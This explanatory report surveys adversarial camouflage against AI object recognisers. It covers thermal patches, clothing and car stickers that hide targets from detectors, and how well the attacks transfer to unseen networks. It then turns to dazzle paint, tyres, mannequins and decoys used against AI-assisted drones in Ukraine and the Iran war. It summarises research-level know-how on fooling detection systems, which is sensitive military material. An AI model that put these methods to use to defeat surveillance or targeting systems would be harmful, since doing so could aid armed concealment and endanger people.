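*Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of clothing on five volunteers, who turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera. The designed shirt had a repeating pattern of insulating squares, so part of the pattern faced the camera whichever way the wearer turned. Fully insulated clothing blocked the most heat but reduced the detector's average precision less than even a random pattern did. A uniformly cool body still has a human outline, which probably explains why breaking up the heat pattern worked better than suppressing it.

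The car stickers gave the largest gap between designed and random patterns. Zhu and colleagues filmed two real Mercedes cars, one black and one white, in outdoor and underground car parks and took 3,688 images from the videos. They filmed each car with designed stickers, with randomly cut stickers and with none. The camera was only 1 to 2 metres above the ground. Views from directly overhead came from 1:24 scale models, heated with hot water and placed on a turntable. In those views, the detector missed 19% of cars even without stickers.

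Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the insulation to the inside of the clothing so that the clothing looks ordinary to the eye. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, they designed the layout of the insulation on a three-dimensional model of a dressed person, covered with real thermal photographs. They tested it against YOLOv9, a much newer detector than the YOLOv3 used in the earlier work. The attack had a success rate of 80% indoors and 77% outdoors, which suggests that newer detectors still have the weakness.

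The arrangement of the patches matters less when they are larger and more numerous. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, four patches, each up to 12% of the person's height across, hid 40.4% of people when the patch positions were calculated and 23.9% when they were random but without overlaps. With seven patches of up to 16%, which could cover much of the body, the rates were 89.9% and 88.4%.

Wei and colleagues tested the shape and position of their single patch separately. In simulation, the success rate was 93.6% with both as designed, 54.2% with ordinary shapes in the designed position, and 59.7% with the designed shape in random positions. They also list 0% with neither as designed, but the paper describes only two control experiments, so this figure may refer to images with no patch.

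The success rate also depends on the threshold. In the distance tests of the aerogel clothing, where the threshold is 0.7, a box that scores 0.65 counts as a success for the attacker. With the threshold of 0.6 used in the car tests, the same box counts as a detection. Average precision covers all thresholds, so it is a fairer measure here.

Results for the same attack can differ greatly between studies. The bulb pattern lowered average precision by 64 points in its designers' simulation, but by only 9.5 points in the *HOTCOLD Block* comparison, which used a different detector and different images. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) calls the earlier test methods inconsistent and proposes a standard set of measures. Until researchers adopt a standard, comparing attacks is more reliable within a single study than across studies.

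### Detectors the designer has not seen

An enemy's network is normally secret, so the pattern has to fool networks other than those used to design it, which is called transfer. The first patterns transferred poorly. In simulation, the bulb pattern computed for YOLOv3 lowered the average precision of two other detectors, Cascade R-CNN by 11.6 points and RetinaNet by 25.9 points.

Designers can improve transfer by minimising the summed scores of several networks. A new bulb pattern computed with three networks produced falls of 35.3 and 47.0 points against the same two detectors in simulation, and 21.7 and 25.2 points with a real board. A version of the aerogel clothing computed in the same way with four networks lowered the average precision of RetinaNet by 40.4 points and Libra R-CNN by 51.9 in physical tests, but that of Deformable DETR by only 16.2.

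Deformable DETR is a transformer, a kind of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. The warm and cold patches also did badly against DETR, an earlier related transformer. They hid 4.5% of people from it, compared with 49.4% from Faster R-CNN. Wei and colleagues suggested that DETR's design might protect it, but the car stickers are evidence against this being a general rule.

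| Detector (simulation) | Designed stickers missed, % | Random stickers missed, % | Bare car missed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, used in the design | 96.3 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| RetinaNet | 86.8 | 17.1 | 4.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 73.4 | 24.0 | 18.9 |
| Libra R-CNN | 79.0 | 28.7 | 16.5 |
| SSD | 95.8 | 45.8 | 15.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 86.5 | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8 | 23.7 | 12.3 |

The column for designed stickers overstates their effect when read alone, because YOLOv3 also missed a quarter of the bare cars and half of those with random stickers. Even so, the designed stickers beat the random ones by 37 to 70 points on all six detectors not used to design them, the best transfer in these studies.

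These six results are simulated, since Zhu and colleagues ran only Faster R-CNN on the images of real cars. Some of the unseen networks, including Cascade R-CNN and Libra R-CNN, also build on Faster R-CNN, the network used in the design. In the tests of warm and cold patches, all the detectors had finished their training on the same public collection of street scenes. A military recogniser would differ in both its architecture and its training images, and perhaps in its infrared band, a combination the published tests hardly cover.

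### Patterns that switch and patterns for two bands

A fixed heat pattern that hides a person against a brick wall may fail against leaves. In *AdvDyn*, a study mainly from China's National University of Defense Technology, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an array of 24 panels whose emissivity changes with voltage, so the pattern can change with the background while the panels stay at the same temperature. A fixed pattern had an average success rate of 76.6% across views, distances and spectral conditions, and switching patterns raised the rate to as much as 91.6% in wild and urban settings. The difference probably overstates the benefit of switching, because 76.6% is an average and 91.6% is a best case.

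Chen and colleagues also changed the objective. Earlier designs lowered the detector's final score, whereas this one is meant to alter the network's internal description of the target until it resembles the background. Different networks may share such descriptions, so the change could help the pattern work against other detectors. However, the two formulas as printed instead reward a target that stays close to its original description and far from the background. This is probably a notation error. The paper presents the panels as protection for military assets but describes the method for images of pedestrians.

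According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a practical attack has to work on many targets, use materials that can produce the pattern, and survive bending. The paper reports that no existing method fully meets all three conditions. Some methods compute a new pattern for each target, so the attacker may have to rebuild or move the patch.

A defender can also combine an infrared camera with an ordinary one and report a target if either detector finds it. Two separate patterns that each work 80% of the time would hide the target from both only 64% of the time, if their failures are independent. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used one patch for both cameras and designed only its outline, which appears in both images. They report success rates of 73.3% and 69.2%. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch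 for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) uses a printed poster for the ordinary camera, with a separately computed cold patch on its back. Neither design affects radar.

### From a car park to a battlefield

Some researchers have attacked recognisers on images of military equipment, but only by editing the images. Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, used the Comanche collection, which shows ten types of target from 72 directions and includes images taken at 688 to 3,403 metres. They trained a network to distinguish small image sections containing a target from sections containing background, with an accuracy of about 99%. They then changed the pixels around each target by

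change = ε × sign(∇J)

Here J measures the network's error, ∇J is how that error changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, whichever increases the error. The detector's performance fell by more than 40%, but an expert could still recognise the targets.

That result shows that a network trained on military infrared images has the same weakness as one trained on street scenes, but it does not show that anyone could exploit it from outside the computer. The attack used the network's internal values and computed a separate change for each finished image. A vehicle crew would have to produce the pattern on hot metal before the enemy took the picture, without knowing the angle or distance.

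*Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022) also tested patches only digitally, on five visible-light photographs of aircraft. Its patches, coloured to blend in, reduced mean average precision from almost 100% to 6.7%, compared with 68.6% for a plain white patch and 69.5% for a black one. The comparison shows that the design matters, but each designed patch was computed for the photograph on which it was tested.

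In the physical tests, success rates fell as distance from the camera increased by a few metres. The aerogel clothing hid its wearer in more than 80% of images taken from 3 to 7 metres away, but its effectiveness fell faster beyond that range. The single insulating patch succeeded 94.7% of the time at 4 metres and 77.3% at 6 metres. The warm and cold patches succeeded more than 90% of the time at 1 and 2 metres, but only about 34% of the time at longer distances within 4 metres. The camera in that test had a resolution of only 160 × 120 pixels.

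Distance matters mainly because the pattern covers fewer pixels when it is farther away. If each pixel covers an angle α (in radians), a panel of width w at distance R spans w / (Rα) pixels. The example below assumes a panel 30 centimetres wide and an image 640 pixels across.

| Field of view | Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels across the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 7 m | 0.9 cm | 35 |
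| 45° | 100 m | 12 cm | 2.4 |
| 3° | 1,000 m | 8 cm | 3.7 |
| 3° | 3,000 m | 25 cm | 1.2 |

A pattern that fails at 10 metres against a wide-angle camera might still work at a kilometre against a camera with a narrow lens, because the lens makes up for much of the distance. At 3 kilometres, fine detail blurs even through the narrow lens, and only patches about as large as a door or an engine cover keep their shape. The vehicle itself is then fewer than 30 pixels long, which also makes it harder to recognise. The pattern becomes clearer in a drone's camera image as the drone approaches its target, so a pattern computed for short range might still disrupt the last part of the attack.

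Vehicles pose another problem because their heat is uneven and keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason why earlier attacks were not tested on real cars, and say that previous infrared attacks on vehicles used model vehicles. One of these, by Wei and colleagues, hid a vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%). When the Tsinghua group applied that method to its simulated full-size car from all directions, the success rate was 15%, below the 18% for random shapes. This was a harsh test for a method designed for one view at a time, but it shows that a high success rate on a model vehicle may be a poor predictor of results on a real one.

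Dust or mud on the low-emissivity film would probably also weaken the contrast, because both emit infrared strongly. The car tests took place in car parks in fair weather, so the stickers did not have to withstand off-road driving.

Like the recognition rates in the flare studies, the success rate is calculated per image rather than per encounter. If the detector's misses were independent, a car hidden in 91.5% of images would have about a 7% chance of staying hidden for 30 images in a row. That chance would be higher if the misses were clustered, but the experiments do not measure it.

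### RAND's objection and the cardboard box

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation conclude that attacks designed to hide objects threaten US military systems less than academic work implies. The attacker needs to know a great deal about the target system and often has no practical way to deliver the attack. Older methods of concealment can be cheaper, easier and more effective. The researchers add that defenders can reduce the risk further by combining sensors and image resolutions.

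The argument that designers know too little about the enemy's recogniser is weaker than it was in 2022. The car stickers worked on six unseen detectors in simulation, and an army that captures an enemy drone may be able to study its recogniser. The stickers also cost about 20 US cents each, so an army could accept frequent failures. But a designer with a captured network still has to guess whether the enemy has since retrained it. After Wei and colleagues trained their detector on examples of the attack, its average precision under attack rose from 43.0% to 91.6%.

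The experiments give mixed support to RAND's preference for simpler methods. Plain insulation did much worse than the designed clothing, and random stickers hardly helped a real car, but large patches placed at random hid people almost as well as designed ones. None of these studies tested a camouflage net or a screen of branches, the simpler methods an army would use instead.

The best-known example of a simple method is a trial by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, which Scharre (2023) describes in *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent several days training a person detector on US Marines who walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the detector without setting it off, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

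The Marines exploited a gap in the network's training data, which showed people walking upright. They did this without access to the network and without computing a pattern. A box should therefore work against any detector with the same gap, while a computed pattern may fail when the network changes. However, a human guard would notice a box moving across open ground.

The trial is only an anecdote about one detector after a few days of training. Nobody tried a computed pattern, so the trial cannot show which method works better. It does support RAND's narrower point that an attacker may not need an adversarial pattern to avoid a recogniser.

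## Painted trucks, mannequins and inflatable decoys against AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Russian forces have tried to protect aircraft, trucks and soldiers from Ukrainian drones and missiles with old tyres, white paint, mannequins and inflatable copies. Like the Marines' cardboard box, these measures require no access to the enemy's network. The public evidence consists of photographs, strike videos and interviews. It includes no trial that measured how a drone's recogniser performs against any of these measures.

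Much of the recent effort is a response to the Hornet, a small fixed-wing attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy that entered Ukrainian service in spring 2025. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws partly on Russian examinations of wreckage, describes a warhead of up to 4.5 kg and two daylight cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL gives a reported price of $6,000. In early 2026 Ukrainian units began using modified Hornets to attack trucks and fuel tankers far behind the front. An Azov corps officer interviewed in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) said his unit's drones could reach 250 kilometres.

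### What the software does and what the operator does

As a Hornet flies along a road, its software searches the camera image for objects on its target list. According to Shumlianskyi, the operator sees on-screen prompts naming the type of each detected target and decides which one to attack. In strike videos from the Azov corps, green boxes mark the potential targets, according to a *Bild* analysis relayed by benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025). Once the operator has chosen a target, the drone flies into it by itself, so one person can oversee several drones.

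The final dive needs simpler software. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision on Russian and Ukrainian drones as the ability to store an image of a target and stay locked on, even if the target moves. Software can do this without identifying the object as a truck. The Hornet locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres, which it covers in 5 to 9 seconds at its top diving speed of 200 km/h. Some dives have reportedly missed because the automatic system did not allow for small obstacles.

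Camouflage can do more while a drone is searching for targets than while it is diving at one. Stripes may keep the software from flagging a truck. But once an operator has selected the truck, the tracker follows it by its appearance at that moment, and bold stripes may be easier to follow than plain green paint.

Accounts conflict on whether a person has to select the target. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown of the defence analysis firm Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards an area and let AI direct them onto targets as they find them. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

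The Azov officer's account reconciles most of this. He told Altman that the software can recognise and attack a target without the operator, but that his corps leaves the decision to a person. He was less clear about how strict this policy is, first saying that a person "usually" takes the final decision, then that only the operator should. His account deserves more weight than Brave1's general assurance because he works with the drones and volunteered information that is awkward for his side. Still, he can speak only for one corps, and outsiders cannot check what he says.

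Feshchuk (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, reported that the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told the state broadcaster Vesti in July 2026 that the Americans had left the choice and destruction of targets entirely to program code, so a Hornet might hit a bus full of children. In October, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he said that the drone has no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition. The two statements are compatible, since a trained recogniser with a fixed target list is a preset algorithm. Kuzyakin made the drone sound reckless in July and unimpressive in October, but neither statement comes with evidence about the operator's role.

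### Tyres on parked bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) gives possible reasons ranging from shielding the aircraft against drones to breaking up their infrared signature. The tyres also seemed to have changed how the bombers appeared in radar images. Some of the covered aircraft had no engines or propellers, so the Russians were also protecting bombers that could not fly.

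The infrared explanation is that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare the scene below with a stored picture. Espreso relayed an unconfirmed report that the land-attack version of Ukraine's Neptune missile has a thermal seeker that works this way. Rubber and thin aluminium warm and cool at different rates, so a layer of tyres could break up the outline of a wing in a thermal image. But Engels is at least 600 kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian territory, and the Neptune's estimated range was 400 kilometres. If the tyres there were meant to confuse a seeker, it was probably on another weapon.

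The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as settling why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft. Her remark, in the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), is narrower and includes nothing about missile seekers or Russian intentions. She was explaining why analysts need to be able to retrain image-recognition software quickly, and gave the "classic unclassified example" of a plane seen from above. She said many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying it as a plane when there are tyres on its wings.

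Earlier in 2024, Moore and her colleague Michael Foster had discussed the Russian bombers in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Foster said that tyres across the wings can defeat AI, but called that the "presumed point" of the measure. Both officials have access to military recognisers, so their account is good evidence that the problem is real. They gave no error rates and did not say which models they meant.

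The tyres change the appearance of a real target, and how long that works depends on how the attacker's software identifies it. A recogniser fails as long as its training images lack aircraft with tyres. An image-matching missile compares the aircraft with a reference picture, so a new picture taken with the tyres in place removes the mismatch without retraining. The Russians could then take the tyres off, but Espreso points out that moving more than a hundred of them takes a lot of time. It also warns that the tyres would feed a fire.

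### Stripes on trucks

Pictures of Russian military trucks with bold white stripes began to circulate in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one like a zebra's and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels.

The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the artist Norman Wilkinson devised high-contrast patterns for British ships. The patterns were meant to make a submarine commander misjudge a ship's speed and heading through his periscope, although he could still see that it was a ship. Paint on a truck must instead prevent the recogniser from identifying it as a truck at all.

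Like the tyres, the stripes change how a real target looks, in this case to daylight cameras. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that anyone computed them as an adversarial pattern.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes would "certainly" affect a detector's performance if its training images did not include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images on which the network was trained. The long-range vehicle tests and the DARPA trial support the mechanism both experts describe, but neither expert could say how large the effect is on a network they had not examined.

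The effect may be modest. Brown says the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment from the war. Russian crews have spent years covering their vehicles with logs, nets, cages and spikes, so the network may already have learned to recognize vehicles with odd surfaces. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, also cites a Russian blogger who doubted that breaking up the silhouette would have any effect on modern algorithms.

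The Azov officer said in early June that no Russian tactic was yet protecting the trucks effectively. But he said this within two weeks of the first pictures, and he named nets and men with shotguns posted every 50 metres, not paint. In NV's *Hornet vs Zebra* in July, commanders said the Hornet had raised the number of successful strikes tenfold in some areas. They were comparing it with earlier drones, so the figure does not measure the paint's effect either.

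Strike videos are poor evidence because units publish their hits but not footage of the trucks their drones flew past. A useful test would compare the share of striped trucks that drones flagged with the share of plain trucks they flagged on the same roads in the same weeks. Ukrainian units may have the recordings needed for this test, but they have good reason to keep the result secret.

### Visible to people and to thermal cameras

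One objection is that white stripes make a truck easier for a person to see. Newdick thinks such paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a drone's camera. An article from *The Economist*, which Infobae published in Spanish, notes that people still fly most combat drones remotely and that the markings are unlikely to fool these pilots.

The objection is strong when an operator watches one drone's video continuously, but weaker when the operator monitors several drones and relies on the software's prompts. At cruising speed, a Hornet covers 500 metres in 15 to 18 seconds. If the software does not flag a truck in that time and the operator is looking at another screen, the drone may fly past.

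If the recogniser flags a truck with probability a and the operator notices it unaided with probability h, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

assuming that the two are independent. As an invented example, suppose the recogniser flags 90% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and that retraining raises the second figure to 95%. An operator with one screen notices 60% of plain trucks and 90% of striped ones. With several screens, those figures fall to 5% and 10%.

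| Operator | Plain truck found | Striped truck found, before retraining | Striped truck found, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one screen | 96% | 94% | 99.5% |
| Watches several screens | 90.5% | 46% | 95.5% |
| Looks only at flagged objects | 90% | 40% | 95% |

When the operator watches one screen, the stripes make the truck easier to see, which almost offsets the recogniser's failure to detect it. When the operator watches several screens, the paint halves the truck's chance of being found. After the recogniser is retrained, in every row, a striped truck is more likely to be found than a plain one. The paint is therefore useful while Ukraine relies increasingly on the software but has not yet updated it.

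Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging, because it does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. This is largely right, since the engine, exhaust and tyres stay as warm as before. Strong sunshine would heat the dark stripes more than the white ones, so the pattern might appear faintly, but it would be unlikely to hide the truck. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, added that much depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the crew also uses thermal camouflage.

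The objection may not yet apply to the Hornet. Shumlianskyi lists only daylight cameras as standard, and Russian reports from early spring 2026 describe a thermal camera as experimental. The known attacks at dusk might mean that some Hornets have a low-light camera, which would still see the stripes. If most Hornets lack a thermal camera, the Russians chose a countermeasure for the right sensor, but a change of camera could make it obsolete.

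### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing it to retrain again. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give details. He told *The Economist* that Ukraine was adapting faster, but outsiders cannot check this.

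If each new paint pattern works until the other side updates its drones, the trucks are protected for a fraction R / P of the time, where R is the time the update takes and P is the time between repaints. If R is longer than P, they are always protected. With a new pattern every 30 days, an update that takes seven days leaves the trucks protected 23% of the time, and one that takes six months leaves them protected all the time.

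In the American discussion of the tyres, Moore warned in 2024 that a six-month update would be pointless if the enemy put something else on the wings the next day, and Central Command aimed to let users build new models in seven days or less. That goal concerned software for analysts, and the published accounts do not give Ukraine's own update time. At the CSIS event, the moderator said his colleague Kate Bondar, who studies AI in the Ukraine war, believes models have to change every week because Russian tactics do.

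Collecting the images may take longer than the training, because a network learns much less from thousands of near-identical frames of one truck than from thousands of different scenes. A rare pattern is therefore slow to enter the training set, but it also protects few trucks. *The Economist* writes that striped trucks will appear in the training data once they are common.

Developers could also prepare the network for new paint patterns. They could render computer models of trucks with thousands of random patterns, much as Westlake rendered ships, so that the network learns to ignore the surface and rely on the shape. Newdick notes that developers can train recognisers quickly in a digital environment, but considers it unclear how hard it would be to cover an endless supply of patterns.

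This solution has a drawback, because the surface helps distinguish military trucks from civilian ones. According to RFE/RL, the green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion would be obvious cues for a recogniser, and civilian vehicles use the same roads. De Cubber warns that a network trained on military buses should not also detect school buses. A network that ignores paint would be more likely to make that mistake.

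In another invented example, 50 military and 1,000 civilian trucks use a road, and the recogniser flags 90% of the military trucks. If it also flags 1% of the civilian trucks, 45 of its 55 reports are right (82%). If retraining raises the share of civilian trucks flagged to 3%, only 45 of 75 are right (60%). The extra 20 reports would take an attentive operator some time to check, but in a fully automatic mode they could lead to 20 attacks on civilians.

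Training the network to look for the stripes would avoid part of this problem. Newdick observes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the paint would mark a truck as Russian and military. But Marijan warns that a network trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

### Mannequins beside the road

In November 2026 UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) described another measure on the supply roads, the use of mannequins to imitate the mobile teams that try to shoot drones down. Photographs showed them in uniforms and helmets on pickup trucks with mock machine guns. According to Exilenova+, a Ukrainian monitoring channel, the Russians had also put mannequins in small shelters and dugouts along the highways.

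These decoys mimic targets and are made for daylight cameras. A mannequin at air temperature would be a poor copy of a person in a thermal image. UNN says the Russians probably want to distract drones that use computer vision, but adds that there is no reliable data on whether this works.

The idea is at least plausible for the Hornet. Shumlianskyi reports that some Hornets switched from their original target to infantry, which suggests that their target list may include mobile fire teams. A recogniser that scores single images could easily label a dressed mannequin behind a gun as a soldier, and it could not detect that the mannequin never moves, which an operator watching for longer might notice.

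The mannequins could also help by deceiving only people. If Ukrainian operators believe that a stretch of road has many gun teams, they may send their drones elsewhere, which would protect trucks on that stretch even if no drone hit a mannequin. The number of wrecked mannequins would therefore not fully measure their success, or show whether software or a person had made the mistake.

### Inflatable tanks and a fake F-16

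Both armies also use full-size copies of vehicles and aircraft. The simplest are wooden frames under canvas, while others are detailed inflatables. Manufacturers include the Russian company Rusbal and the Czech firm InflaTech, which has supplied Ukraine with inflatable Leopard 2A4 tanks, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of *Forbes* reporting. Some modern decoys carry infrared and radar reflectors, and some have motorised turrets. The Ukrainian company TEMERLAND is developing remote-controlled dummy tanks on truck chassis, so a lack of movement would no longer reveal that they are decoys.

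Russia also appears to buy decoys from China. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*, drawing on an investigation by *The Daily Telegraph*, describes a manufacturer called Gauss, which sells inflatable aircraft, armoured vehicles and missile systems. Some of the aircraft reportedly cost several hundred dollars. The company advertises models that imitate a vehicle's heat and radar signature, but its advertising doesn't establish how well they do so.

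*The Telegraph* found that Russia imported at least $121.8 million of goods from China in the customs category that covers inflatable military products. The category also includes camping and sports equipment, so it is unclear how much Russia spent on decoys. Russian media had reported decoy purchases of almost $600,000 in 2021.

These decoys differ in the sensors they are meant to fool. A plain inflatable works against daylight cameras, a heated one may also work against thermal imagers, and reflectors can add a radar signature. The cheapest decoys are flat paintings. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Such a painting may look real in a photograph taken from directly above, but it lacks the height and heat of a real vehicle.

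There is good evidence that weapons have hit decoys in this war. In 2024 a Russian Lancet, an attack drone that can circle while it looks for a target, destroyed a Ukrainian copy of a Leopard 2A4 in Donetsk Oblast. Another Russian drone, a BM-35, reportedly struck what Moscow said was an F-16 at Kanatove airfield, but open-source analysts later identified the aircraft as an imitation.

It is unclear from either account whether a person or a recognition model chose the target. At Kanatove, people on the Russian side at least believed afterwards that the aircraft was real, unless Moscow knew it was fake and announced the hit anyway. The strikes therefore show that the decoys were good enough to fool the Russian targeting process as a whole, but not that a neural network mistook wood or fabric for a tank or an aircraft. Decoys can also fail. Footage from a Ukrainian drone showed what looked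 like a group of Russian T-72 tanks, but a closer look showed that they were inflatable.

Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk, wrote in War on the Rocks in October 2026 that armies should direct deception at the enemy's automated sensing and classification as well as at commanders. He had seen a fake radio call draw Russian soldiers out of a bunker, but said that the effect on classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a decoy's signature to work only for a short time before the enemy retrains its classifiers. His caution is more credible because he founded a company that develops decoys and would gain from a stronger claim.

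Maurin also explains why drones have made expensive decoys harder to justify. He puts high-end inflatable armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000, which made sense against a Javelin anti-tank missile costing more than $200,000. A $10,000 decoy has to draw two $6,000 Hornets for the attacker to spend more than the defender. It would have to draw more than 25 small kamikaze drones at $400 each, a price that excludes the special sensor and the explosive. An inflatable aircraft that costs a few hundred dollars pays for itself with the first Hornet it draws. A more expensive decoy can still be worth its price if it saves a real tank or keeps the enemy's drones busy while troops move.

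## Dummy launchers and AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. A main aim was to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and their mobile launchers. Five weeks later, US intelligence officials acknowledged that Iran had set out dummy launchers and that they did not know how many of the launchers the US had hit were real. US forces were using recognition software to help choose targets, on a far larger scale than Ukraine's Hornet units. The public evidence shows that the dummies made the damage harder to count, but it does not show that they fooled the software.

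### From a yellow box to a strike

The main American targeting software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which Al-Monitor (2026) describes as a narrow experiment, begun in 2017, to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the system from the target recognition software in the wider Maven programme. The system is a map-based display that combines many sources of data, 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024. The recognition software supplies some of that data.

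The recognition models search satellite images and drone video and mark each possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result in the same system. A large language model answers questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections, so a false detection might influence more than one decision.

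Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that people make the final decision to strike, according to Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране*. Cooper represents one of the warring parties, and his statement does not specify whether those people study the images or glance at a label. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the extent of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

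A target can also enter the system without image recognition, for instance from an intercepted message or an old list of military sites. The number of targets US forces struck using Maven therefore does not measure how many image recognition found.

### A thousand targets in a day

According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. O'Connor (2026), in *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after one month. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, citing a Central Command fact sheet, gives more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The longer period fits better with Mint's *United States only confident that about one-third of Iran's missile arsenal*, which reports just over 10,000 targets by 25 March.

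In a sworn court statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said more than 2,000 munitions were used against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı* reports that he credited Maven and the language model Grok.

How closely people could check each target depends on how many people were checking, and that number is not public. CSIS describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. As an illustration, 20 people on duty around the clock for a day could give each of 1,000 targets 29 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give each target 48 hours. Many first-day targets were probably fixed sites that analysts had studied before the war. Analysts cannot prepare this way for a mobile launcher, because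 it may drive away. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

### Counting launchers

*The New York Times* published the main report on the dummies, "Iran Is Quickly Repairing Missile Bunkers, U.S. Intelligence Says", on 3 April, according to Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*. A fuller summary, Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says*, describes widespread use of decoys, launchers in caves and bunkers, and crews who returned damaged underground sites to service within hours. The officials cited were unnamed, and the summaries give no number of dummies.

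Official claims and leaked assessments of the damage differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Date (2026) | Origin of the figure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | Launchers | About 60% of an estimated 470 destroyed or disabled |
| Late March | US intelligence, through Reuters | Missiles | A third certainly destroyed, another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried |
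| Early April | US intelligence, through CNN | Launchers | About half intact, some of them buried |
| Early May | US intelligence, through *The New York Times* | Missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz | Iran had regained access to 30 of 33 |
| June | President Trump | Missiles | 22% left |

The Israeli and CNN figures come from QOSHE's *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck*, a copy of a *Times of Israel* report. The May figure is in Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*, and Trump's is in Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman called the CNN report "completely wrong".

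Israel's claim implies that 188 of 470 launchers were still usable, while CNN's "about half" would be 235 of the same 470. Launchers buried under rubble count as disabled in Israel's figure but intact in CNN's, so 47 buried launchers would account for the difference even if no dummies were hit. The difference therefore cannot be used to estimate how many dummies were hit.

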